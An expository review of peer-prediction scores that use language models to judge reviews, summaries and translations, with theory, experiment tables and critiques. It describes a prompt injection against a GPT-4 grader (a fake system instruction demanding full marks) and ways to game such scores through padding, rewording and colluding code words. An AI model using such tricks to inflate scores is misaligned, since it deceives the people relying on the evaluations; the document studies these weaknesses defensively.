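TVD-MI has such a high ceiling because it levels off at 1. Mode collapse barely lowers that ceiling, since 200,000 equally likely pairs are enough to give 0.999995. For the same reason, TVD-MI is nearly the same for two authors who share 12 nats of information as for two who share 40.

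Nor does the theorem rule out Shannon information for modest claims. The same answers, "same" for 80% of true pairs and 10% of mismatched ones, imply that the responses share at least

0.8 · ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.36 nats,

because reducing each pair to a yes or no cannot add information. Robertson and Koyejo point out that this quantity, computed from the model's answers, is different from the one in the theorem. Some of the test's practical advantage may therefore come from the simple question and not from the choice of total variation.

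The paper's abstract states that measures such as total variation "maintain polynomial guarantees under attack", but the theorem does not cover language models that score text. The adversary in the proof chooses a probability distribution and writes no text. The theorem also applies only to estimators that use which responses recur and how often, whereas a scoring model processes the words. Changing the capitalisation of a response might confuse one model and not another, and the theorem cannot predict which. Finding out takes experiments, and Robertson and Koyejo tried four attacks of this kind.

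### When honesty is the best strategy

The argument about incentives is separate from Theorem 3.3 and rests on the data processing inequality. If payments rise in proportion to the true information, the inequality makes honesty a dominant strategy, one at least as good as any distortion, whatever the peer does. The journal version of the paper (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) limits this claim to people who alter only their own signal and have "no shared coins", meaning no common source of randomness.

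The guarantee is only "at least as well" because some distortions don't lower the score. Suppose a reviewer privately considers a quarter of papers excellent, a quarter decent and half bad, and the peer calls 90% of the excellent ones good, 70% of the decent ones and 20% of the bad ones. TVD-MI is 0.30. If the reviewer stops distinguishing excellent from decent papers, TVD-MI stays at 0.30, while Shannon information falls from 0.30 bits to 0.28. Robertson and Koyejo write that honesty is the only best strategy when f is strictly convex, but the f for total variation is not strictly convex. The claim is too strong even for Shannon information, whose f is strictly convex, since the reviewer in the earlier table who swapped "good" and "bad" scored the same as an honest one.

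Agreements between reviewers are a more serious gap. Suppose two reviewers don't read the papers but share a secret list that randomly assigns one of 100 code words to each paper, and each includes the assigned word in their review. Their true pairs always share a code word and mismatched pairs share one only 1% of the time, so their TVD-MI is 0.99. The data processing inequality does not prevent this, for the same reason it does not prevent overlap from a shared language model. Repeating a single phrase in every review would not raise their TVD-MI, since the phrase would appear in mismatched pairs too.

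The payment scheme does nothing to discourage this. Robertson and Koyejo treat the scoring model as a player as well and pay it the sum of everyone else's scores. Because a score can fall short of the true information but not exceed it, a model that responded to the payment would do best by judging pairs as accurately as possible. But code words would raise its pay along with the reviewers', so it would have no reason to object to them. (In the experiments, the scoring model is an ordinary GPT-4o-mini with a fixed prompt, and nobody pays it or trains it on its score.)

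An author working alone can pad a response with likely details so that it overlaps with other responses. Robertson and Koyejo have not tested an agent that optimises for this overlap. They note that a cap on scores limits how much the padding could inflate them, but would not stop a bad response from scoring higher than a good one.

**Errors of the scoring model.** In practice, payments would depend on the measured score, to which the data processing inequality does not apply. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, expresses the difference as

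score = best achievable score − regret,

where regret is what the scoring model loses by not using the best rule for the responses in front of it. Altering a response cannot raise the first term, but it can reduce the second. Suppose honest reviews have a TVD-MI of 0.9 and the model, which misses some matches, scores them at 0.7. A reviewer who moves the name of the paper's method into the first sentence adds no information, yet the model may now recognise more true pairs and give a score of 0.85. The most the reviewer can gain is the regret, 0.2.

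Xu, Lu and colleagues derive a similar limit for scores that can err in either direction. If the average score is within ε of the true information for every manipulation in some class, no manipulation in that class can gain more than 2ε. They call this a strong condition, because it requires the model to be accurate on strange, manipulated text as well as on ordinary reviews. Nobody has measured ε for a real scoring model, and the error is likely to be largest for the cleverest manipulations.

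*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* avoids the problem for reports that take only two values. It constructs a score from six samples, and the score's expected value is itself a form of mutual information, so the data processing inequality applies directly to the average payment. No comparable construction exists for a language model reading free text.

Unlike the true mutual information, a fixed scoring rule can penalise a consistent lie. Robertson considers two workers who see the same fair coin and report it. Under the rule "same if the reports match", true pairs always match and mismatched pairs match half the time, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If one worker starts reporting the opposite, true pairs never match and the score drops to 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. An organiser who chose the best rule after the change would use "same if the reports differ", and the score would stay at 0.5. A language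 model reading ordinary prose resembles the fixed rule, so it may also penalise a consistent lie.

### From pairs to single responses

To score one response, the organiser can compare it with a peer response to the same source and with a response to another source. The score is 1 if the model labels only the first pair "same", −1 if it labels only the second pair "same", and 0 otherwise. At the rates used above, and if the model's two judgments are independent, a response would score 1 in 72% of cases, 0 in 26% and −1 in 2%. The average is 0.7, but the standard deviation is 0.5, so a single score is weak evidence of a response's quality.

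Comparing each response with many peers reduces noise and helps to show which author is at fault. A careless response should match poorly with nearly all its peers, while a careful one should match poorly mainly with careless ones. Robertson and Koyejo had about 30 agents respond to each item, which allows 870 ordered comparisons. A variant by Xu, Lu and colleagues gets more information from each comparison by splitting the peer response into separate statements and asking a model whether the response under test supports each one. It then subtracts the support found for statements taken from an unrelated response. They report that the variant resists manipulation better than the original on several datasets and agrees more closely with human ratings.

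Noise in the peer's work lowers a careful worker's score as well. If two workers each report a fair coin correctly 90% of the time, each report contains 0.37 nats of information about the coin, but the two reports share only 0.22 nats. For AI workers, Robertson proposes rerunning the same worker instead of using peers. The worker does a task twice. If the two results differ in type, the payment is −1. If they match, the worker does new tasks until a result matches the first, and the payment is the number of new tasks minus 1. A worker that always reports the coin correctly needs two new tasks on average and so earns 1 on average, while a worker that always gives the same answer needs one new task and earns 0.

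Robertson proves that the average payment equals the Pearson information that the results carry about the task, and gives a second scheme for Shannon information. The proof assumes that the scoring model sorts all possible results into consistent types, that the worker does not remember earlier runs, and that the number of runs has no fixed limit. The payment rewards consistency, not truth, so a model that makes the same mistake every time it sees a particular task still gets full credit.

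Comparing every response with every other one soon becomes expensive. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, can reduce the number of comparisons. It explains a person's result on a question by the person's ability and the question's difficulty, and usually passes the difference between them through an S-shaped curve. An item response model from October 2025 leaves out the curve, a choice known as an identity link, and sets the score of agent i on item j, averaged over peers, to

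s_ij = θ_i − b_j, kept between −1 and 1,

where θ_i is the agent's ability and b_j is the item's difficulty. If this is right, one agent's lead over another is the same on every item, and scores on some items are enough to predict the rest.

Real scores roughly fit this pattern. Across three domains, one agent's lead over another changed from one item to the next by a median of 0.08 to 0.15, and by about half a point or more in the worst 5% of cases. Transforming the scores beforehand with one of the usual curves raised the median to between 0.25 and 0.59. Part of that increase is only a change of units, since the logistic transformation at least doubles small differences.

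With a third of the scores observed, the model predicted held-out scores with a root-mean-square error of 0.117, and its ranking of the agents correlated at 0.972 with the ranking from the full data. Ranking agents therefore takes only about a third of the scores. Individual predictions are less reliable, because the error is large relative to the scores' standard deviation of 0.31. Below about 15% coverage, it is difficult to keep every agent and item connected to enough others. The choice of scoring model also affects the results somewhat. On 100 medical articles, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B produced agent rankings that correlated at 0.872, but their estimates of the items' difficulty correlated at only 0.687.

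The shortcut is less suitable for catching an individual bad response, because it assumes that a weak agent is weak on every item. That assumption fails for an agent that works honestly on most items and distorts a few. If nobody scores the distorted responses, the model will fill in ordinary scores for them.

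## Experiments on reviews: degraded text, model-written text and instructors' grades

In 2024, Lu and colleagues tested whether these scores fall when a real review is replaced with a worse one, using language models that are now several generations old. They picked a paper or a restaurant at random, drew two of its reviews, and scored the first against the second. They then replaced the first review with a worse text and scored that against the same second review.

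Their conference data were 911 reviews of 300 papers from ICLR 2020, when few reviewers could have had a model write for them. They also used 198,444 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. The scoring model was again Llama 2, but GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 for rewriting the restaurant reviews, which are shorter and simpler.

### From an average gap to a single review

Lu and colleagues made reviews worse by swapping in a review of a different paper or restaurant, deleting every other sentence, or deleting every other judgment from the rewritten list. The average GPPM score fell in all three cases. But with 500 pairs of conference reviews and 1,000 pairs of restaurant reviews, even a small average fall can be statistically significant. An editor needs to know how often the score is right about a single review, which the average doesn't show.

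The published figures allow a conversion. The fall in score varies from pair to pair in roughly a bell curve, so if its mean is *m* and its standard deviation is *s*,

chance that the original scores above its replacement = Φ(m / s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A ratio of 0 gives 50%, which is guessing, and a ratio of 1 gives 84%.

| Change to the review | Mean fall (nats) | Standard deviation | Original scores higher |
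|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR: swap in a review of another paper | 20.8 | 20.5 | 84% |
| ICLR: delete every other judgment | 8.9 | 10.5 | 80% |
| ICLR: delete every other sentence | 5.1 | 15.3 | 63% |
| Yelp: swap in a review of another restaurant | 5.0 | 10.9 | 68% |
| Yelp: delete every other judgment | 0.4 | 5.6 | 53% |
| Yelp: delete every other sentence | 0.5 | 7.3 | 53% |

A review of the wrong paper scores higher than the real one in about one in six cases, and a review of the wrong restaurant does so in about one in three. Lu and colleagues suspect that restaurant reviews are harder for a model to predict because they are shorter and more varied. But each test used only one of a restaurant's roughly 200 reviews as the peer response, so averaging over many peers might remove much of the noise.

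Review text contains information that numerical ratings lack. Lu and colleagues computed a score from the ratings alone, using past data to estimate how reviewers' ratings are related. When they replaced a review with one of another paper, this score fell by 0.34 standard deviations, while the GPPM score fell by 1.01. The score from the Judgment variant, which needs no token probabilities, fell by 0.51, equivalent to putting about 70% of pairs in the right order.

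Deleting sentences was harder to detect than deleting judgments, probably for two reasons. Many sentences only summarize the paper, and the rewriting step drops those anyway. The rewriting model also had to process the shortened review from scratch, and any change in its wording adds noise to the score.

All these percentages overstate how well a detector would work, because both versions of a review concern the same paper and are scored against the same peer response. An editor looking for careless reviews has to compare scores across papers, and those scores also vary because the peers' reviews differ.

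The degradations also differ from real shirking. A real shirker writes a complete review with little in it, whereas deleting every other sentence of a careful review leaves text by someone who read the paper. Swapping in a review of another paper is unrealistically easy to detect, since most editors would notice it without a score. Lu and colleagues also treat every original as careful work, but some ICLR reviewers presumably skimmed. Some of the pairs therefore compare one poor review with another, which makes the score look worse than it is. Finally, no reviewer knew about the score or had any reason to try to raise it, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study more sophisticated manipulation.

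Easy tests can favour the wrong method. Token-Raw, which skips the rewriting, ordered 96% of ICLR pairs correctly when the replacement was a review of another paper, and 74% when half the sentences were missing. It did better on both tests than the version with rewriting, probably because it gives credit for shared summaries of the paper. When the prompt did not include the abstract, this advantage disappeared on model-written reviews, which also contain such summaries.

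In 2024, Robertson and colleagues ran a similar test with their Difference of Entropies estimator, on a simple translation task and on reviews from ICLR 2023. Unmodified reviews consistently scored above manipulated ones. The scores also correlated with BLEU, a standard measure of how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation.

In 2025, Robertson and Koyejo reran this estimator and a two-way version of GPPM with Llama 3.3 70B, a scoring model more than a year newer than Llama 2. They used reviews of 100 ICLR 2023 papers. GPT-4o-mini had written nearly all the reviews, under good-faith, careless or deceptive instructions. The Difference of Entropies separated good reviews from bad ones with a *d* of 0.68, and GPPM with 0.73. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), or about 0.69 and 0.70, which means each method would still put about three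 in ten pairs of good and bad reviews in the wrong order.

### Reviews that a language model wrote

A reviewer who wants to save time is more likely to paste the paper into a chatbot than to delete sentences from a review. Lu and colleagues simulated this by giving GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the full text of each ICLR 2020 paper and asking for a review. They then replaced the human review with the model's.

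With GPPM, the GPT-4 reviews scored 2.90 nats lower than the human ones on average, and the standard deviation of the differences was 20.49. The average gap is thus 0.14 standard deviations, so the human review scored higher only about 56% of the time. The result is still highly significant (p = 0.0008) because with 500 pairs the standard error of the average is only 0.92. A small p-value is evidence that the average gap is above zero, but the two groups of scores can still overlap almost completely.

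GSPPM, which conditions on the abstract, did better. The average gap rose to 5.36 and the standard deviation fell to 14.72, so the human review scores higher about 64% of the time. For GPT-3.5, conditioning reduced the gap slightly, from 10.02 to 9.20, but reduced the standard deviation more, from 19.29 to 14.17. Most of the benefit in that case came from less noise, as the theory suggested it might.

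| Chance that the human review scores higher | Against GPT-3.5 | Against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPPM, rewritten text | 70% | 56% |
| GSPPM, rewritten text | 74% | 64% |
| GPPM, original text | 60% | 49% |
| GSPPM, original text | 72% | 71% |

The version that uses the original text, with the abstract in the prompt, gets the best result against GPT-4, 71%. But it hardly distinguishes GPT-4 from GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 was clearly the better model. Lu and colleagues suspect that it responds to the writing style, which the two models share. If so, it partly detects machine-written prose, and it would also lower the score of a careful reviewer who asked a model to polish their English.

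To rank a typical human reviewer above GPT-4 with 95% confidence, an organiser would need to average scores over about 135 papers with GPPM or about 21 with GSPPM, assuming the differences on separate papers are independent. A conference reviewer usually reviews only a handful of papers.

Lu and colleagues assumed that human experts write better reviews than GPT-4, and their scores were consistent with this. Xu and colleagues soon found cases where the order reversed. For their benchmark, GRE-bench, they had 20 language models review 300 papers from ICLR 2023 and scored each review against human ones. Within most model families, larger models scored higher. Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest, averaged 20.3, 24.1 and 25.8 nats under GEM.

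Several of the larger models also scored above the human reviewers, both under GEM and under GEM-S with the abstract. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong models repeat all the contributions and limitations that a paper's authors state, while human reviewers leave out points that seem minor or that the authors have already made. The prompt may also have helped, since it required at least four strengths and four weaknesses, each with detailed arguments, and a long list is more likely to overlap with what another reviewer wrote. When Xu and colleagues also conditioned on a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the authors state, the human reviewers again scored highest.

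This result is a problem for catching reviewers who paste papers into a chatbot. A reviewer who copied Claude 3 Opus's answer would on average have scored higher than one who did the work, unless the organiser also conditioned on the authors' own claims. The score correctly reflects the information about the paper in the copied review, but it does not measure who did the reading. Current models are far stronger than any that Xu and colleagues tested, and people surveyed at AAAI-26 rated openly labelled AI reviews above human ones on most criteria. The human lead that Lu and colleagues measured in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what the same test would find in late 2026.

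GRE-bench also ranks some models oddly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, averaged 17.3 nats, below the 18.7 nats of Llama 3.1 8B, which is about 80 times smaller. R1 moved slightly ahead, 47.5 to 46.5, when the scoring model had 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. The two scoring models produce largely similar overall rankings, but they can order a particular pair of models differently.

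Xu and colleagues also compared the GEM ranking with the models' results on other benchmarks. The correlation was 0.74 with HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday passage, but only 0.37 with MATH, a set of competition math problems. The GEM score may therefore depend more on a general sense of what reviewers tend to say than on the technical skill needed to find an error in a proof.

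### Padding, rewording and reviews based on the abstract

To compare GEM with an LLM judge, Xu and colleagues changed human reviews of the same 300 papers in six ways. Three changes removed information: deleting every other sentence, deleting every other sentence and having GPT-4o fill the gaps, and replacing the review with one that Claude 3 Sonnet had written from the abstract alone. The other three were meant to preserve the information: having GPT-4o reword the review, having Llama 3.1 reword it, and adding the same empty sentences to every section.

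The judge was GPT-4o, which graded each review on understanding, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness. GEM and GEM-S used GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews and Llama 3.1 8B to score them. The table gives the change in average score, in standard deviations.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete, then have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
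| Substitute a review based on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Have GPT-4o reword the review | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Have Llama 3.1 reword the review | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Add empty sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The judge was much better than GEM at detecting deleted sentences. Its *d* of 1.29 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.82, against 0.61 for GEM. Much of that lead came from the review being incomplete and shorter. When GPT-4o filled the gaps, restoring the review to about its original length, the judge's penalty shrank by two thirds, though it was still larger than GEM's.

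The judge wrongly scored the abstract-only reviews 0.72 standard deviations above the human reviews, so a review by a model that had seen only the abstract would outscore a human one about 69% of the time. However, the abstract-only reviews had a different author as well as less information, so the judge may simply score model-written prose higher. It also gave higher scores to reworded reviews, which is consistent with this explanation, but those gains were much smaller.

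GEM-S was the better of the two elicitation scores at detecting abstract-only reviews, as expected, because it gives no credit for information in the abstract. Its *d* of 0.57 corresponds to an AUC of 0.66. Unlike the percentages for GPPM, this figure takes into account differences between papers, so it is closer to what an editor would experience.

A low GEM-S score is still a weak basis for accusing anyone. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 reviews were written from the abstract alone, and an editor investigated the 100 reviews with the lowest scores. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, about 21 of the investigated reviews would be abstract-only. The other 79 would be ordinary reviews, and the editor would miss 79 abstract-only ones.

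Older measures of text similarity failed in other ways. BLEU penalised abstract-only reviews by 0.69 standard deviations, more than GEM-S did, but it penalised harmless rewording by GPT-4o by 0.98. BERTScore, which compares a neural network's representations of word meanings, scored abstract-only reviews 0.84 standard deviations higher than human ones.

Xu and colleagues also ran most of these tests on long Yelp reviews. Replacing a review with one of a different restaurant lowered the judge's score by only 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.52 for GEM. GEM-S fell by only 0.28, perhaps because its synopsis, the restaurant's categories, already contains part of what two reviews of the same restaurant have in common. Rewording raised the judge's scores by 0.30 to 0.45 and left GEM's almost unchanged.

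In practice, GEM's resistance to padding depends on how well the model that rewrites the reviews discards it. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiments with Llama 3.2 90B in place of GPT-4o for that step. Empty sentences then raised GEM scores by 0.14 standard deviations, slightly more than they had raised the judge's scores. Rewording by Llama 3.1 raised GEM scores by 0.12, and GEM's penalty for abstract-only reviews shrank from 0.19 to 0.08. Since empty sentences add nothing about the paper, these gains came from errors in the estimate. Better rewriting models should strengthen the protection, but a reviewer who finds padding that the model keeps could still gain.

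### Agreement with instructors' grades

Student work offers a more natural test because nobody has to degrade the reviews artificially. Xu and colleagues used about 180 reviews by students in a graduate machine-learning course of one another's project proposals. Each of the 30 proposals had at least four reviews, and an instructor had graded every review A, B or C. They computed the rank correlation between each automatic score and the instructor's grades.

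The GPT-4o judge had the highest correlation, 0.54, followed by GEM-S at 0.48 and GEM at 0.43. Without the rewriting step, GEM's correlation was only 0.30. With so few reviews, each of these figures has a margin of error of about 0.1, so the judge's lead over GEM-S may be due to chance. When Llama 3.2 90B was the rewriting model, GEM's correlation dropped to 0.27.

Length may explain part of the agreement. One of the baselines, the precision version of BARTScore, measures how probable a review is given another review, and it tends to fall as a review gets longer. In the ICLR tests, it rose when the researchers deleted sentences and fell when they added empty ones. Its correlation with the instructor's grades was −0.51, so with its sign reversed it would have matched the grades about as well as GEM-S did. The instructor probably gave longer reviews better grades, perhaps rightly, since a student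 who puts in more work usually has more to write. But this means a score can agree with the grades while measuring little more than length.

Grades don't measure effort either. A weak student may work hard and get a C, while a strong one may get an A with little effort. This hardly matters to an editor who wants useful reviews, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to accuse a reviewer of shirking.

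Wu and Hartline tested ElicitationGPT on three university courses in which students reviewed one another's homework. The method compares each student's review with the instructor's rather than with a peer's. GPT-4 first condenses the instructor's reviews of an assignment into a list of points, such as whether a proof's base case is correct. It then records whether the student agrees with each point, disagrees or does not mention it. A student gets half credit for a point they leave out, and the reward for being right is greater when the instructor's verdict is unusual. For example, if one submission in five has a certain flaw, a student earns 1 for spotting it and 0.625 for correctly saying that a submission lacks it.

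Wu and Hartline ranked the students by their average score over the whole course. They compared this ranking with the instructor's scores for the written reviews and with the students' overall course grades, which include homework and exams. As a baseline, they asked GPT-4 to score each student's review directly by comparing it with the instructor's.

| Rank correlation | Algorithms 1 (23 students) | Algorithms 2 (24 students) | Mechanism design (12 students) |
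|---|---|---|---|
| ElicitationGPT and instructor's scores | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 grader and instructor's scores | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| ElicitationGPT and course grades | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 grader and course grades | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Instructor's scores and course grades | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The direct grader matched the instructor better than ElicitationGPT did in the two undergraduate algorithms courses, perhaps because its prompt contained the instructor's marking scheme. ElicitationGPT matched the instructor better in the graduate course on mechanism design. In all three courses, ElicitationGPT's scores also tracked course grades better than the instructor's scores did, even though course grades include the instructor's marks for reviewing. Wu and Hartline conclude that ElicitationGPT's scores are less noisy than the instructor's, and report that large disagreements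 often came from one or two outlying marks by the instructor.

The evidence is thin, though. With 12 students, a correlation of 0.59 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to almost 0.9. Wu and Hartline also tried four scoring rules, and the table shows only the most consistent one, which counts just the two topics with the most points. In the second algorithms course, the two rules that counted every topic had correlations of only 0.32 and 0.33 with the instructor's scores.

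The direct grader was also easy to manipulate. When Wu and Hartline added a fake system instruction to give full marks at the end of a student's review, GPT-4 gave full marks. They then warned GPT-4 in the prompt that reviews might contain such tricks and told it to give those reviews zero. This stopped the crude version, but a subtler request for a slightly higher score, described as harmless, still raised scores by an average of 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

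ElicitationGPT proves a theorem that limits this kind of trick. A student who has not looked at the homework cannot expect to score more than someone who writes "I don't know", whatever text they submit and however badly GPT-4 misreads it. GPT-4 turns the student's text into a list of answers without knowing which of the instructor's reviews the answers will be scored against, so a fixed text amounts to a fixed guess. Under a proper scoring rule, a guess cannot score higher on average than admitting ignorance. The theorem does not cover students who have read the homework and also use a trick.

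Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered the correlation with the instructor's scores from 0.65 to 0.18 in the first algorithms course and from 0.65 to 0.11 in the second. Wu and Hartline attribute the drop to the step that condenses the instructor's reviews. GPT-3.5 tended to split related points across several topics, so the rule that keeps the two largest topics often kept the wrong ones.

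## Experiments on models told to shirk or distort

In 2025, Robertson and Koyejo told a language model to do a task badly, in up to 15 different ways, and measured whether the scores dropped. This imitates a careless reviewer more closely than the cruder method of deleting every other sentence from a careful review. They preregistered the study, publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

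### One model with thirty sets of instructions

The study covers ten sets of texts, or domains. Two are for translating German into English, seven are for summarizing texts such as medical articles, bills, news and Reddit stories, and one is for reviewing ICLR 2023 papers. In each domain, Robertson and Koyejo gave GPT-4o-mini about 30 different prompts and treated each prompt as a separate agent.

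| Type of agent | Number per domain | Example for summaries | Example for peer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 4–6 | Give the most important facts in three or four bullet points | Take detailed, accurate notes |
| Restyled | 10–16 | Use poetic language | Use too much jargon |
| Strategic | 4–10 | Subtly change numbers, places or outcomes but keep the story plausible | Describe a significantly different method in similar terminology |
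| Low-effort | 4–5 | Write exactly three bullet points of at most five words each | Take notes of two or three sentences per section |

The translation prompts were blunter. One strategic agent simply had to "intentionally provide a misleading translation."

The reviewing agents first took notes on the paper according to their own instructions, then turned the notes into a review using a shared template. A low-effort agent therefore still submitted a complete review with a summary, strengths, weaknesses and ratings, as a real shirker might. The reviews from one of the four faithful "agents" were real ones written by ICLR reviewers, not by a model.

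Robertson and Koyejo disclose three changes to their registered plan, which had three domains and four categories of agent. They expanded it to ten domains and merged the categories into two groups. The good-faith group contains the faithful and restyled agents, whose prompts were meant to preserve information, and the problematic group contains the strategic and low-effort agents. They also added an analysis of single items after discussing the plan with an AI reviewer.

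The merger matters most because it determines what counts as good work. The good-faith reviewers include one that repeatedly makes unfair comparisons with other papers, one that obsesses over notation, and one that glosses over limitations. Their reviews may contain plenty of information about the paper, but few editors would want them. The merger therefore favours methods that measure information over methods that measure quality.

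TVD-MI used GPT-4o-mini as its scoring model, while GPPM and the Difference of Entropies used Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o-mini also served as a baseline LLM judge, choosing the better of two responses, once with the source text in its prompt and once without. The other baselines were BLEU for translations and ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. An agent's score on an item combined the results of comparing that agent with every other agent.

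### Large gaps between groups, modest ones between items

The first analysis compares the good-faith group with the problematic group. The table gives Cohen's *d*, with the ratio of source length to response length after each domain's name.

| Domain | TVD-MI | GPPM | Difference of Entropies | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT14, translation (1.1) | 3.32 | 0.70 | 1.61 | 2.53 | 0.24 |
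| OPUS Books, translation (1.3) | 3.08 | 0.73 | 2.66 | 3.50 | −0.62 |
| SAMSum, dialogues (4.8) | 6.14 | 2.52 | 2.52 | 2.70 | 0.54 |
| PubMed, medical articles (6.7) | 6.53 | 3.18 | 2.01 | 8.14 | 3.25 |
| Multi-News, news (9.0) | 6.55 | 2.70 | 1.53 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| BillSum, legislation (9.3) | 5.91 | 3.59 | 2.24 | 4.23 | 0.16 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, news (13.8) | 5.87 | 3.42 | 2.06 | 3.55 | 0.72 |
| Reddit TIFU, stories (16.1) | 7.23 | 3.76 | 2.52 | 2.70 | 0.05 |
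| XSum, news (18.5) | 6.69 | 2.85 | 1.89 | 3.39 | −0.28 |
| ICLR 2023, peer review (20.2) | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.26 | −1.69 |

All three elicitation scores passed the preregistered threshold of *d* = 0.5 in every domain. Robertson and Koyejo report an average of 5.2 for TVD-MI, although the ten values in their table average 5.3. Both figures are far above 0.8, which is conventionally considered a large effect.

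But these values describe group averages. Robertson and Koyejo used the paired version of *d*, which is the mean gap between the two groups' average scores on each item, divided by that gap's standard deviation across items. Averaging removes most of the noise in individual scores. Suppose that good-faith and problematic summaries differ by one standard deviation, so that a good-faith one outscores a problematic one 76% of the time. If an item has 14 good-faith summaries and 15 problematic ones with independent errors, the gap between the averages has a standard error of 0.37, and the paired *d* is 2.7. It rises further if some agents score consistently higher or lower than the rest of their group, because a constant difference doesn't make the gap vary between items.

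The second analysis is closer to the problem of catching one bad response. For each item, Robertson and Koyejo computed how often a pair of faithful agents scored higher than a pair with one faithful and one problematic agent. They left out the restyled agents. For a medical article, they compared 6 faithful pairs with 60 mixed ones. The table gives the average AUC.

| Domain | TVD-MI | GPPM | Difference of Entropies | Judge with source |
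|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT14 translation | 0.710 | 0.703 | 0.664 | 0.559 |
| OPUS Books translation | 0.703 | 0.743 | 0.737 | 0.681 |
| Seven summarization domains | 0.732–0.772 | 0.638–0.698 | 0.655–0.714 | 0.541–0.626 |
| ICLR 2023 peer review | 0.544 | 0.417 | 0.484 | 0.492 |

TVD-MI did best in nine of the ten domains, but it misordered more than one in five comparisons even on the Reddit stories, its best domain. An AUC of 0.77 corresponds to a *d* of about 1 between individual scores, far below the 7.23 for the groups.

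In peer review, TVD-MI was barely better than guessing, and the two log-probability methods were worse. The measured AUC for the Difference of Entropies was 0.484, far below the 0.69 estimated earlier from its *d*, so converting these group effects into detection rates can be misleading.

The human reviews may have contributed to the poor result. They appear in half of the faithful pairs but only a quarter of the mixed ones. If human reviews have less in common with GPT-4o-mini's reviews than those have with each other, the faithful pairs score lower for a reason unrelated to effort or honesty.

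More data about each agent helps in some domains. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (Robertson, 2025) later reanalyzed the same scores by averaging each agent's results over many items and then ranking the agents. On the medical summaries, the AUC for ranking faithful agents above problematic ones was 0.983, which means the ranking got about one in 60 such pairs wrong. With a third of the scores, the AUC was 0.938 for OPUS Books but only 0.646 for peer review. A supervisor who sees hundreds of summaries from each agent can therefore identify most of the bad agents, even though single comparisons are unreliable.

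The result for reviews was weak even after averaging, which suggests that noise is not the main obstacle. A reviewer told to be dismissive, or to promote its favourite methods, can still write about the right paper in detail. Its reviews then overlap with honest ones on every paper, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

### Same-source questions and quality questions

The study's cleanest comparison is between TVD-MI and the judge without the source, because both gave GPT-4o-mini only two responses at a time and differed only in the question. The average *d* was 5.3 when GPT-4o-mini judged whether the responses came from the same source, and 0.3 when it judged which response was better.

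In three domains, the judge without the source scored the problematic group higher. Robertson and Koyejo mention XSum and peer review but omit OPUS Books, where *d* was −0.62. They also count six of ten domains as successes for this judge, but only four of its *d* values are above 0.5. The total reaches six only if it includes −0.62 and −1.69, from domains where the judge ranked the groups the wrong way round.

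The −1.69 for peer review may partly reflect how the reviewers were grouped. If the judge marked down the reviewer who makes unfair comparisons and the one obsessed with notation, it may have judged their quality correctly, but the analysis counts those low scores as errors because both reviewers are in the good-faith group.

Giving the judge the source raised its average *d* considerably, to 3.5, above GPPM at 2.4 and the Difference of Entropies at 2.0. It also beat TVD-MI on PubMed, 8.14 to 6.53, and on OPUS Books, 3.50 to 3.08, though the second difference is within the margins of error. TVD-MI usually beat the judge that could read the source and greatly outperformed the one that could not, but the results don't support a general claim that measuring information works better than judging quality.

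Robertson and Koyejo describe the judge with the source as near random on single items, with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.63, but their table lists 0.681 for OPUS Books. TVD-MI's lead on single items is also hard to interpret, because the test suits it better. TVD-MI measures how much two responses share, so a pair of faithful responses should score higher than a mixed pair. A judge chooses a winner. A perfect judge would pick the faithful response from every mixed pair but would have no clear preference between two faithful ones. To include the judge, Robertson and Koyejo gave the winner 1 and the loser 0, so its AUC depends on how well that conversion preserves its preferences. On PubMed, the judge separated the groups better than any other method, yet its AUC was only 0.624.

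The average scores of individual agents on the CNN/Daily Mail articles show what each question detects. A higher score is better in every column.

| Summary | TVD-MI | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.636 | 0.234 | 0.117 |
| Faithful agent | 0.702 | 0.876 | 0.832 |
| Agent that changes facts | 0.371 | 0.324 | 0.672 |
| Agent that hints at a conspiracy | 0.623 | 0.703 | 0.777 |
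| Low-effort agent | 0.386 | 0.355 | 0.370 |

Without the article, the judge could not detect the changed facts and scored the falsified summaries 0.672. TVD-MI scored them low because the altered numbers and places no longer matched those in other summaries. The judge with the article also scored them low.

Both judges scored the human summaries lowest of the five. The human summaries averaged 43 words and the faithful agent's averaged 106, so the judge may have marked them down for being short. The judge may also favor prose like its own, and GPT-4o-mini wrote all the other summaries.

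TVD-MI was worse at detecting invented additions. The agent that hints at a hidden agenda scored 0.623, almost the same as the human summaries. It was prompted to summarize the article and add suggestions that the article did not contain, so the real facts were still there to match. A fabrication lowers mutual information only if it replaces or obscures true information. Catching this kind of distortion would require another check, such as comparing each statement with the source.

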